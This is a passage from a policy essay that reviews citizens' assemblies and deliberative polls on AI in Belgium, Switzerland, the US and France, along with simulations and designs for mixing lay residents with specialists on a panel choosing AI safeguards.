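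It had three broad questions: how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. Members first told each other what they thought of AI. They then saw demonstrations of 15 applications and wrote questions for experts to answer. They chose their own themes and discussed them in rotating groups. On the last weekend, experts criticised the draft, and members voted on whether to include each of nine key messages, all of which passed almost unanimously.

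Much of this fits the advice in the previous section. Members set the agenda before any expert had framed it, and they heard many speakers. But the organisers chose not to explain how AI works, because they thought citizens' expertise was "social and human, not technological". A panel comparing safeguards would need some of that explanation. Fifteen demonstrations of existing applications also draw attention to everyday uses.

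Members answered the same questionnaire before and after the panel. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, which is odd, because in its message on work the panel warned of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions. The questionnaire measured attitudes, and the organisers report no control group, so we can't tell whether members had learned something or had only been reassured.

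EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a smaller assembly for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. Its guiding question, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, was what role we want AI to play in our society. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and 734 people completed a survey. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and a weighted lottery picked 40. The weighting lowered the share with a university-level education from 49% of the volunteers to 37.5% of the final group.

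Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the main introduction on the first day and spoke again on the second. Members also heard from two national politicians and from Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++. The members identified eight clusters of issues, reduced them to five and gave each to a separate working group. The groups drafted proposals, and the whole assembly discussed them and voted where it had to choose. The organisers count 20 final proposals, although their English translation lists 19. The proposals include a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for works made by humans. An exit survey of 39 members found a statistically significant shift towards more favourable opinions of AI on average. The final report gives no knowledge test results.

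Dividing the work by topic makes it less likely that a person with a useful heuristic will work on the issue where it applies, which the organisers may not have noticed. If one adult in 20 has the heuristic, a random group of 40 has an 87% chance of including at least one person who has it. When the 40 are split into five groups averaging eight members, the group working on the relevant issue has only a 34% chance. The full assembly could still amend the drafts, but only on the final day. Belgium's rotating groups reduce this problem, and so would giving every group the same question, as in the plan for the example panel.

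### Fixed proposals and company sponsors

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 Deliberative Poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law. The law regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, rather than generative AI. The organisers compared participants with control groups, so they could separate the effect of the deliberation from the effect of that month's news. Neither the Belgian nor the Swiss organisers report using control groups. The Colorado sample is small, however, and if its control group were the same size, a difference of less than about 19 percentage points in the share supporting a proposal could easily be due to chance.

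Because the proposals came from an existing law, participants mainly judged other people's answers. That's a sensible way to find out what the public would think of a law after some reflection, but it gives participants little opportunity to find a better one.

The same laboratory works with Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and other companies to run an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, participants consider how agents should act, what limits they should observe and how to trade off convenience, privacy and control. In an announcement from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, says the forum helps companies develop products that respond to public opinion.

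A company can learn a lot from the forum even if participants never agree, because a product can have different settings for different people. But there is no correct answer to how much privacy someone should give up for convenience, so the forum can't show whether a varied group finds correct answers. If companies sponsored a panel on safeguards in the same way, they would also have a financial interest in which packages of safeguards it considered.

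### An online dialogue with 33,922 participants

Between June and October 2025, a French coalition that included the public bank Caisse des Dépôts and the research institute Inria asked how AI could improve people's lives while limiting the risks. Make.org's *Comment l'IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?* (2025) reports 33,922 participants, 1,025 proposals and 102,236 votes. An algorithm used the votes to identify the most popular ideas, which the organisers grouped into seven themes.

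This looks like an application of Landemore's argument for numbers, but a heuristic can help only if someone who has it makes a proposal. At most 1,025 of the 33,922 participants made one, assuming one author per proposal. By the formula for coverage, 1,025 people chosen at random would have about a 10% chance of including someone with a heuristic that only one adult in 10,000 has, compared with 97% for 33,922 people. The participants were volunteers rather than a random sample, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

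Each participant also cast only about three votes on average, and each proposal received about 100. If each of the 1,025 proposals had the support of 60% of the public and received 100 independent votes, the highest-scoring proposal would still get about 75% by chance. Organisers of a dialogue this large should therefore put the leading proposals to a second set of voters. They could also invite people to improve those proposals, which would make the process more like a tournament than a vote on first ideas.

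The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers a different kind of online dialogue, with seven rounds and more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Its interface uses AI to find out what people think and why. Those reasons could help in counting lines of reasoning if someone sorted them by method rather than by opinion.

### Which of them discussed catastrophe

In EPFL's survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. When respondents chose priorities for Swiss policy, 21.3% of their choices were for preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI and 9.1% were for preventing unemployment. Yet the assembly devoted one of its five issues to work and none to losing control of AI. The preamble to its proposals calls for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously, but the proposals don't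 include a way to impose them.

If the 40 members had the same concerns as the survey respondents, about 25 of them would have shared this worry. They may have thought that Switzerland could do little about it. Or the briefing may have steered them toward other subjects. According to the EPFL AI Center, Salathé's introduction covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives. It's also possible that the subject was among the eight clusters and was cut when the assembly reduced them to five, but the final report doesn't name the eight.

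The Belgian panel came closest to the subject of AI risk when it discussed war. It wanted humans to remain responsible for what machines do in combat and called for global agreements that include basic rules for AI in armed conflict. Its other messages concerned work, education, deepfakes, the environment and Europe's economic position. The Stanford poll and the industry forum covered regulation and product design.

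Several events in 2026 also addressed other questions. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports on a one-day stakeholder assembly, not a lay panel, in which 99 people produced recommendations on skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes about 150 randomly selected citizens who discussed AI as one of many influences on democracy. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on how the country should handle AI's effects on society.

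Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) presents the conclusions of a group that studied and deliberated on AI risk for five weeks, then made recommendations by consensus. The first recommendation is about the water and energy that data centres use. The document doesn't describe how the organisers recruited members, so the inquiry can't serve as evidence about people picked by lot.

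*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. The audience had chosen to come and was already very worried, so these figures are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

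They are still useful alongside the Belgian and Swiss results. People who spent several weekends with demonstrations and academic speakers became more favourable to AI, while people who heard from a speaker who had written a book about extinction became more worried. The audiences and questions were too different for a direct comparison, but the briefing probably had a lot to do with whether people became more favourable or more worried. Organisers shouldn't treat a change of opinion in either direction as a sign that members now judge the risk better.

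### The cases against the conditions

In this table, "not reported" means that the organisers' published account gives no result. They may have collected the information without publishing it.

| Case | Was scoring shared? | Was capability tested? | Were heuristics varied? | Were sources independent? | Search or vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian panel, 2024 | No, the questions covered many goals | Not reported | Not reported, but backgrounds varied | Partly: many speakers, but common demonstrations | Search, then a vote on each message |
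| EPFL assembly, 2025 | No, it asked what people want from AI | Not reported | Not reported, but backgrounds and politics varied | Doubtful: one expert gave the main introduction | Search in separate groups, then votes |
| Stanford poll on AI policies, 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Closer to a vote, on existing proposals |
| Industry-Wide Forum | No, it asked about trade-offs between values | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Closer to a vote |
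| French online dialogue, 2025 | No, it set two goals without weighting them | Not reported | Not reported, but anyone could propose an idea | Not reported | Vote on first ideas |
| AI Risk Inquiry, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Consensus after five weeks |

The columns on capability and heuristics matter most for the diversity-beats-ability result, and they contain no measurements, so none of these cases is evidence for or against it. The Belgian organisers asked members whether citizens drawn by lot could develop a vision on complex issues, and the average answer rose from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 5. That measures members' confidence in citizens like themselves, which could rise without the panel getting any better at the task.

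The Belgian panel's near-unanimous votes don't show that it reached the unanimity the theorem predicts for a successful group, because members were voting on whether to include broad messages, such as that AI should help people without replacing them. Someone who wants to ban a workplace system and someone who wants to subsidise it could both vote for that. On more specific ideas, members disagreed and, like Ana and Ben, weighed different things. One opposed making polluters pay for AI's environmental costs, on the grounds that it would mostly punish research and development. Another asked why AI should be charged when other communication technologies aren't.

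A more specific question would make it easier to see whether members were scoring alike. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* describes a jury of Brussels residents who considered an imaginary AI system for allocating electricity during a shortage. Members could still disagree about who should get the electricity first, but they would all be judging the same system.

### Looking for answers that experts had missed

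If a varied public searches differently from experts, it should sometimes propose good answers that experts haven't thought of. Most of the recommendations in these reports are familiar. The EPFL assembly's tax on AI providers resembles the robot tax in the Belgian report, and Bill Gates had suggested taxing robots in 2017. The assembly's label for human creation resembles one from the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, which began certifying books as written by humans in January 2025. The Belgian panel's idea of a universal basic income is much older than current AI.

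Press Club Brussels points out that the Belgian panel's concerns about deepfakes and the environment go beyond the EU's AI Act. For example, the panel wanted the law to class deepfakes as high risk. But legislators reject or ignore plenty of expert proposals, so the gap between what these citizens wanted and what legislators had passed doesn't show that experts had missed anything.

A few proposals are better candidates for new ideas. The EPFL assembly wanted more public money for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and dance, so that people would keep meeting each other as AI spread. The Belgian panel suggested pairing elected politicians with technical experts, as some companies pair a general manager with a technical one. It also suggested that companies pay into a fund for verifying data, with government oversight. Neither report compares its proposals with what experts had already published,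 so we can't confidently call any of these ideas new. None of them is aimed at catastrophic risk.

The published lists may also leave out the most original ideas. The EPFL assembly kept two proposals for each issue and audience, and voted when it had to choose between proposals. If only one member saw the value of an unusual proposal, it would probably have lost the vote. The final report doesn't list the rejected proposals, so readers can't look for it there.

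Testing whether a panel's proposals are new requires a dated list of expert proposals, compiled before the panel starts. People who don't know where each proposal came from can then check it against the list. They will miss some matches, and if they overlook 10% of the precedents, a panel with 20 entirely familiar proposals will appear to have two new ones. The organisers should therefore put the same number of proposals from specialists through the same procedure. If four of the residents' proposals and five of the specialists' are unmatched, the test gives no evidence that the residents were more original. Unmatched proposals may still be poor, so specialists from opposing camps should judge whether each one would improve an existing package.

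### What the organisers were trying to do

Most of these organisers weren't trying to outperform experts. Missions Publiques, which helped run the Belgian panel, says members described what is and isn't desirable in AI's development rather than listing recommendations. EPFL's organisers wanted to gather people's perceptions, concerns and expectations and encourage informed public debate. The Collective Intelligence Project argues that AI laboratories shouldn't decide alone how the technology evolves.

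For these purposes, many of the answers in the table aren't failures. An organiser who wants to know what people value has no reason to make them all score the options alike, and excluding people for misjudging safeguards would make the result less representative. Members of the EPFL assembly rated their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4 out of 11 and the university's neutrality at 9.8, which suggests that they thought the assembly succeeded. A government could reasonably rely on such a panel to learn which risks people are willing to accept, but it would need other evidence before relying on the panel's judgment of which safeguards work.

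Landemore makes a different kind of argument for an assembly on frontier AI in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026). She and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of laboratories and governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating, but each player stops cooperating if they doubt that the others will cooperate. Developers and countries could slow down together if each were confident that its rivals were doing the same. Landemore and Tang argue that this takes verification and a witness all sides find credible, and that evaluators the laboratories engage can't reassure a rival.

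This argument depends on whether people trust the assembly, which organisers could check by asking the rival developers and governments. The argument could hold even if the members were no better than specialists at choosing safeguards. But a trusted assembly that chose an ineffective package would give everyone false confidence, so its members would still need a way to judge whether a package works.

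### What a future panel should record

A panel that wants to claim better answers as well as legitimacy should publish the following, without members' names:

1. **The question and the rankings.** Give the exact wording, the criteria and any limits the government set, along with each member's private ranking of the packages before the briefing, after it and at the end.
2. **Recruitment at every stage.** Say how many people the organisers invited, how many volunteered and how many took part, as EPFL did, and add members' occupations and the lines of reasoning they used in an open task.
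3. **First ideas and their sources.** Record these before members meet an expert or see a demonstration.
4. **Results of the seeded test.** Publish them for each pair of packages, before and after the briefing.
5. **The briefing.** List the speakers, their employers, the packages they favour and which members heard them.
6. **Every proposal, including the rejected ones.** Note whether a member, an expert or a facilitator suggested it, who changed it and how the vote went.
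7. **Opinions about catastrophe.** Ask for a probability before and after, as Kestin and Soares did, and ask a control group of volunteers who don't attend.
8. **A comparison with specialists.** Give a group of specialists the same question, time and outside help, and have people who don't know who wrote the packages judge all of them.

The last item is the most expensive, but without it nobody would know whether a panel that met every condition had done better than the specialists. One package from each side would not be enough, because either group might have been lucky. Splitting 50 residents and 50 specialists into five groups each would produce ten packages to rank. If the two sides were equally good, the chance of the residents' packages filling the top five places would be 1 in 252.

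## Combine experts and lay members where conditions fail

A government could put residents and specialists on one panel instead of having them compete with separate packages. This may be the simplest repair when a lay panel fails a condition. Specialists can contribute rare technical heuristics and correct the comparisons that most residents get wrong. Residents may be able to improve a package where all the specialists are stuck.

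### The best mix in the simulations

Holman and colleagues looked for the best group of nine on the ring, with steps of up to 12. They started with nine random solvers and replaced them one at a time with top scorers. They also built a "maximum diversity" group, whose members repeated each other's step sizes as little as possible. Grim and colleagues give the exact numbers from what are essentially the same simulations:

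| How members combine | Best group on the least predictable rings | Best mix on smoother rings | Share of top scorers in that mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | maximum diversity | 7 or 8 top scorers, 1 or 2 random solvers | 78% to 89% |
| Tournament | maximum diversity | 3 or 4 top scorers, 5 or 6 random solvers | 33% to 44% |

The maximum diversity group did best at smoothing factors of 0 to 2 in relay and 0 to 3 in a tournament. When groups worked in relay on the original ring, including up to three top scorers made little difference, but each additional one made the group worse, and nine top scorers did worst. The relay pattern for smoother rings is clear only above a smoothing factor of 8. In a tournament, every mixed group beat both nine top scorers and nine random solvers, however smooth the ring.

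Mixing helps because top scorers are good at finding higher values, and the others can move them on when they get stuck. Suppose points 0 to 8 on a smooth ring have values of 70, 60, 50, 65, 80, 95, 80, 65 and 50, and the next few points are all below 70. A top scorer with steps of 1, 8 and 12 is stuck at point 0. A random solver with steps of 4, 9 and 10 can move from there to point 4, which has a value of 80, but then she gets stuck too. The top scorer can then take a single step to point 5, which has a value of 95 and which neither could have reached alone from point 0.

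One or two outsiders can be enough because top scorers duplicate each other. If the top scorers use only steps 1, 6, 7, 8 and 12 between them, a randomly chosen solver has about a 95% chance of adding at least one of the other seven steps, and two add about three on average. The group loses very little by replacing two top scorers, since the seven top scorers who remain probably have the same steps.

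Coverage doesn't explain everything, though. In relay on smoother rings, eight random solvers and one top scorer beat the maximum diversity group, even though that group had every step size. A group's step sizes determine where it can get stuck, but where it does get stuck also depends on who moves and when. This may be why a tournament can include more outsiders. A weak proposal does no harm in a tournament, whereas in relay one member can lead the whole group to a low peak.

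The charts behind these results give the best group at each smoothing factor a score of 1 and the worst 0, so they show the order of the groups but not the size of the gaps between them. Those gaps may be as small as the best solvers' lead over random solvers on smooth rings. The shares of specialists may not hold for larger groups. In a panel of 50, they would mean 39 to 44 specialists in relay or 17 to 22 in a tournament, but many of those specialists would be repeating one another.

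The random solvers are also much more like specialists picked without checking their records than like untrained citizens. They come from the same pool as the top scorers and never accept a worse answer, so they all meet the capability condition. An organiser who wants to replace them with residents must first show, with something like the seeded test, that residents can recognise a better package. Holman and colleagues warn that supporters of rule by experts can't rely on these results without further work, and the same goes for supporters of mixed panels.

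### Residents or specialists from other fields

If a group of AI specialists needs people who search differently, the organisers could invite residents or specialists from other fields. The better choice depends mainly on whether the organisers can say what the group is missing.

Suppose 40 AI specialists lack six useful heuristics, each known to one adult in 20. Ten residents picked by lot would bring 2.4 of the six on average. If the organisers can name four of the heuristics and know which professions use them, four specialists from those professions can supply them. Filling the other six of the ten seats by lot then raises the average to about 4.5. As before, the lottery helps only with heuristics that are fairly common.

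Residents are less likely to depend on the field's employers and funders. Outside specialists may be better at judging evidence, but they can share AI specialists' professional blind spots, such as assuming that staff follow written procedures.

The organisers can test this by giving the AI specialists' best package to 20 residents and 20 outside specialists, and asking each for one improvement. AI specialists from opposing camps then judge the suggestions without knowing who made them. If they accept eight from the outside specialists and one from the residents, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The organisers should also check how many of the eight suggestions differ, because eight people with the same idea add only one heuristic.

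### Mixed bodies in practice

The best-documented mixed bodies combine citizens with politicians. In December 2019, the parliament of the Brussels region changed its rules to allow committees of 15 members of parliament and 45 citizens chosen by lot. Reuchamps, in *Belgium’s experiment in permanent forms of deliberative democracy*, expected the committees' influence to depend on how well the two groups deliberated together.

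*Fusing representative and deliberative democracy* (Simon and Vrydagh, 2023) describes the first five committees, on subjects such as 5G, homelessness and biodiversity. Each met for four days, heard experts and wrote recommendations. The citizens then voted in secret and the politicians in public, but only the politicians' vote was binding.

Simon and Vrydagh observed that the politicians knew more about the issues and had more experience of debate, and that some had a disproportionate influence, even though the facilitators were trained and most politicians meant well. The researchers couldn't tell how far the recommendations were the citizens' own ideas. During the biodiversity committee, citizens drafted a recommendation to protect the Friche Josaphat, a piece of natural land. Socialist politicians pressed the head of the facilitation team to rule the subject out, and the team refused.

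None of Simon and Vrydagh's interviewees called the committees a failure, but they spoke to eight politicians, two officials, two practitioners, a guarantor of the process and an expert, and no citizens. In an evaluation that the Bertelsmann Stiftung summarises, 95% of the politicians spoke well of the citizens' contribution. This is also weak evidence of the citizens' influence, because a politician might say so even if the citizens had changed nothing. According to Democracy Technologies, the parliament of Wallonia has since used the same ratio, with 30 citizens and ten politicians.

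Ireland's constitutional convention of 2012 to 2014 had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair. In *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum*, Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2019) drew on interviews, surveys and data from the table discussions, and found no evidence that the politicians dominated the discussions. They found a slight liberal bias among the politicians, whom the parties had selected, but it seems to have had little effect on the outcomes. The politicians do appear to have influenced the convention's position on electoral reform, a subject on which they have experience and a lot to lose.

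The convention seated members at mixed tables of eight, changed the tables between meetings, had trained facilitators give everyone a chance to speak, and used secret ballots so that parties couldn't control their members' votes. These precautions may have helped. A British experiment in 2015 had a worse result. Researchers ran one assembly of citizens and another, in a different city, that also included politicians. Citizens in the mixed assembly were more likely to feel that some members dominated, and they mostly meant the politicians. With only one assembly of each kind, the difference could also have come from the cities or the people. The British assemblies lasted two weekends, while citizens in the Irish convention had more than a year to gain confidence.

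Including politicians can help get a panel's recommendations adopted. After citizen-only assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario proposed electoral reforms, the main parties stayed out of the referendum campaigns, and the proposals failed. But politicians aren't essential. Ireland's next assembly had none, and its recommendation to remove the constitutional ban on abortion passed in a 2018 referendum.

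These bodies are a weaker guide to mixing residents with technical experts. Politicians have power and debating skill, while specialists may be right more often, so deferring to them can be sensible. Boards that review research on people are a closer comparison. In the United States, such a board must have at least five members, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. The rule doesn't guarantee that the non-scientist has any influence. To measure that influence, a board could record every member's private judgment before the discussion and check how often the decision moves towards the non-scientist's.

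### When it makes sense to defer

A resident can talk for as long as a specialist and then vote as the specialist recommends, so equal speaking time doesn't show that residents think for themselves. Whether this deference matters depends on how good the residents' own judgment is.

Suppose a table has one specialist, who picks the better of two packages 70% of the time, and six residents. If all six copy her, the table is right 70% of the time. If each resident judges independently and is right 60% of the time, the majority of the seven is right about 74% of the time. If each resident is right only 55% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time, and the residents would do better to copy her.

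Deferring to specialists does more harm while the panel is still looking for ideas than when it is comparing them. If a nurse keeps quiet about false alarms because a specialist seems satisfied, the panel can't consider what the nurse knows. This is another reason for residents to write down their ideas before any specialist speaks, even if they later rely on the specialists to compare them.

Organisers can measure deference by adding a specialist's recommendation to some pairs in the seeded test. They should warn members that some recommendations are deliberately wrong. If members choose the better package 80% of the time without advice but only 45% when the advice is wrong, they are relying too heavily on it.

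### Four designs for the example panel

The government could combine residents and specialists in four ways. It could seat them at the same tables, or ask specialists to review the residents' proposals, which is close to what Amir and colleagues suggested for crowds that have good ideas but judge them badly. It could also have specialists write the packages and residents look for flaws in them, or run two separate panels and compare their answers.

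| Design | Condition it repairs | Condition it leaves unmet | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tables | Coverage: the panel gains rare technical heuristics. | Independence: residents may follow their table's specialist. | Residents' private rankings move towards the specialist's, and few accepted changes come from residents. |
| Lay proposals, expert review | Capability: residents no longer have to judge every comparison. | Variety among the reviewers, who may share a mistake. | Reviewers accept a proposal less often when they think a resident wrote it. |
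| Expert options, lay challenge | Variety: residents may see a flaw that specialists miss. | Capability: residents may find a weak objection convincing. | Challenges change the wording but never the safeguards. |
| Parallel panels, compared answers | Independence: neither group can copy the other. | Shared scoring: somebody still has to say which answer is better. | Judges from each side prefer their own side's package. |

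The rule for accepting proposals makes a big difference to an expert review. Suppose residents submit two good ideas and 40 poor ones to three specialists, who judge independently. Each specialist accepts a good idea 70% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time. These are the average numbers that get through:

| Rule | Good ideas accepted | Poor ideas accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer is enough | 1.9 | 19.5 |
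| Two of the three must agree | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| All three must agree | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A unanimous rule loses most of the good ideas, which defeats the purpose of asking residents. With a majority rule, the panel has about six ideas to examine more closely. But if the reviewers share a blind spot, they will tend to reject the same good ideas under any of these rules. Reviewers should come from opposing camps and give written reasons, so that residents can ask for a second look.

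The example panel could sensibly use these designs in stages. Residents and specialists would first write proposals separately, and reviewers from opposing camps would remove the ones that clearly don't work. Mixed tables would then develop the rest in a tournament, since the simulations suggest that a tournament makes better use of outsiders. At the end, residents who hadn't worked on the winning package would look for flaws in it. If most residents fail the seeded test even after a better briefing, the specialists should make the final comparison, and the government should say that they did.

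No mix of specialists and residents can make the chance of catastrophe observable. If both groups share a false belief about what developers will do, panels of every design in the table could recommend the same bad package.

### If inclusion needs no epistemic case

People could also object that the public's place on a panel shouldn't depend on whether it finds better answers. They might base this objection on consent, fairness or exposure to risk, and each of these reasons would change the panel's design.

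If the reason for including lay members is consent, a panel of 50 can't give it on behalf of a whole country. The panel can only show what terms people might accept once they understand the risk, and a legislature or a referendum would then have to decide. Members must also be free to reject all the packages. In the example panel they aren't, because they are asked only which safeguards leave the lowest chance of catastrophe.

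If the reason is fairness, everyone should have the same chance of a seat and the same vote, which makes it hard to justify reserving seats for rare ways of thinking. Specialists could give advice but would have no extra votes. Organisers could use the seeded test to improve the briefing but not to exclude anyone.

An AI catastrophe could kill people anywhere, and a country of 80 million has only about 1% of the world's population, so exposure to risk is a reason to draw the panel from a much wider group than one country normally would. The burdens of safeguards are spread less evenly. A long delay might matter most to patients waiting for a treatment that AI could help find, so they might deserve more seats when the panel discusses delay.

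On any of these grounds, members don't need a shared scoring function. If Ana cares more about safety and Ben cares more about what people lose by waiting, the panel can report their disagreement to the government without resolving it.

The quality of the panel's answer matters as well as the fairness of its procedure. The philosopher David Estlund has objected to purely procedural defences of democracy that if fairness were all that mattered, we could toss a coin. A defender can reply that fairness requires listening to what people want, which a coin ignores. But the quality of the answer still matters, particularly for consent. If members accept a package because they believe it leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, and it really leaves 4%, they haven't agreed to the risk they are running.

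One solution is to give residents and specialists different questions. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that assemblies say what society values and how much risk it will bear, set limits on emergency powers in advance, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because this requires speed and specialised knowledge, and sharing the details widely could be dangerous. Xiyue argues for this division but doesn't test it. The two roles also overlap, because people can't decide how much risk to accept without some estimate of what each safeguard does.

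In the example panel, residents could decide how much delay is acceptable and what evidence they would need before accepting a risk. A mixed group would then search for the safest package within those limits, and the residents would check that the group had respected them. The government should also have to respond to the residents and explain why if it rejected their limit on delay. A note from the Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies (2026) suggests building reasoned responses from institutions into a deliberation from the start, along with citizen committees that track what happens afterwards.
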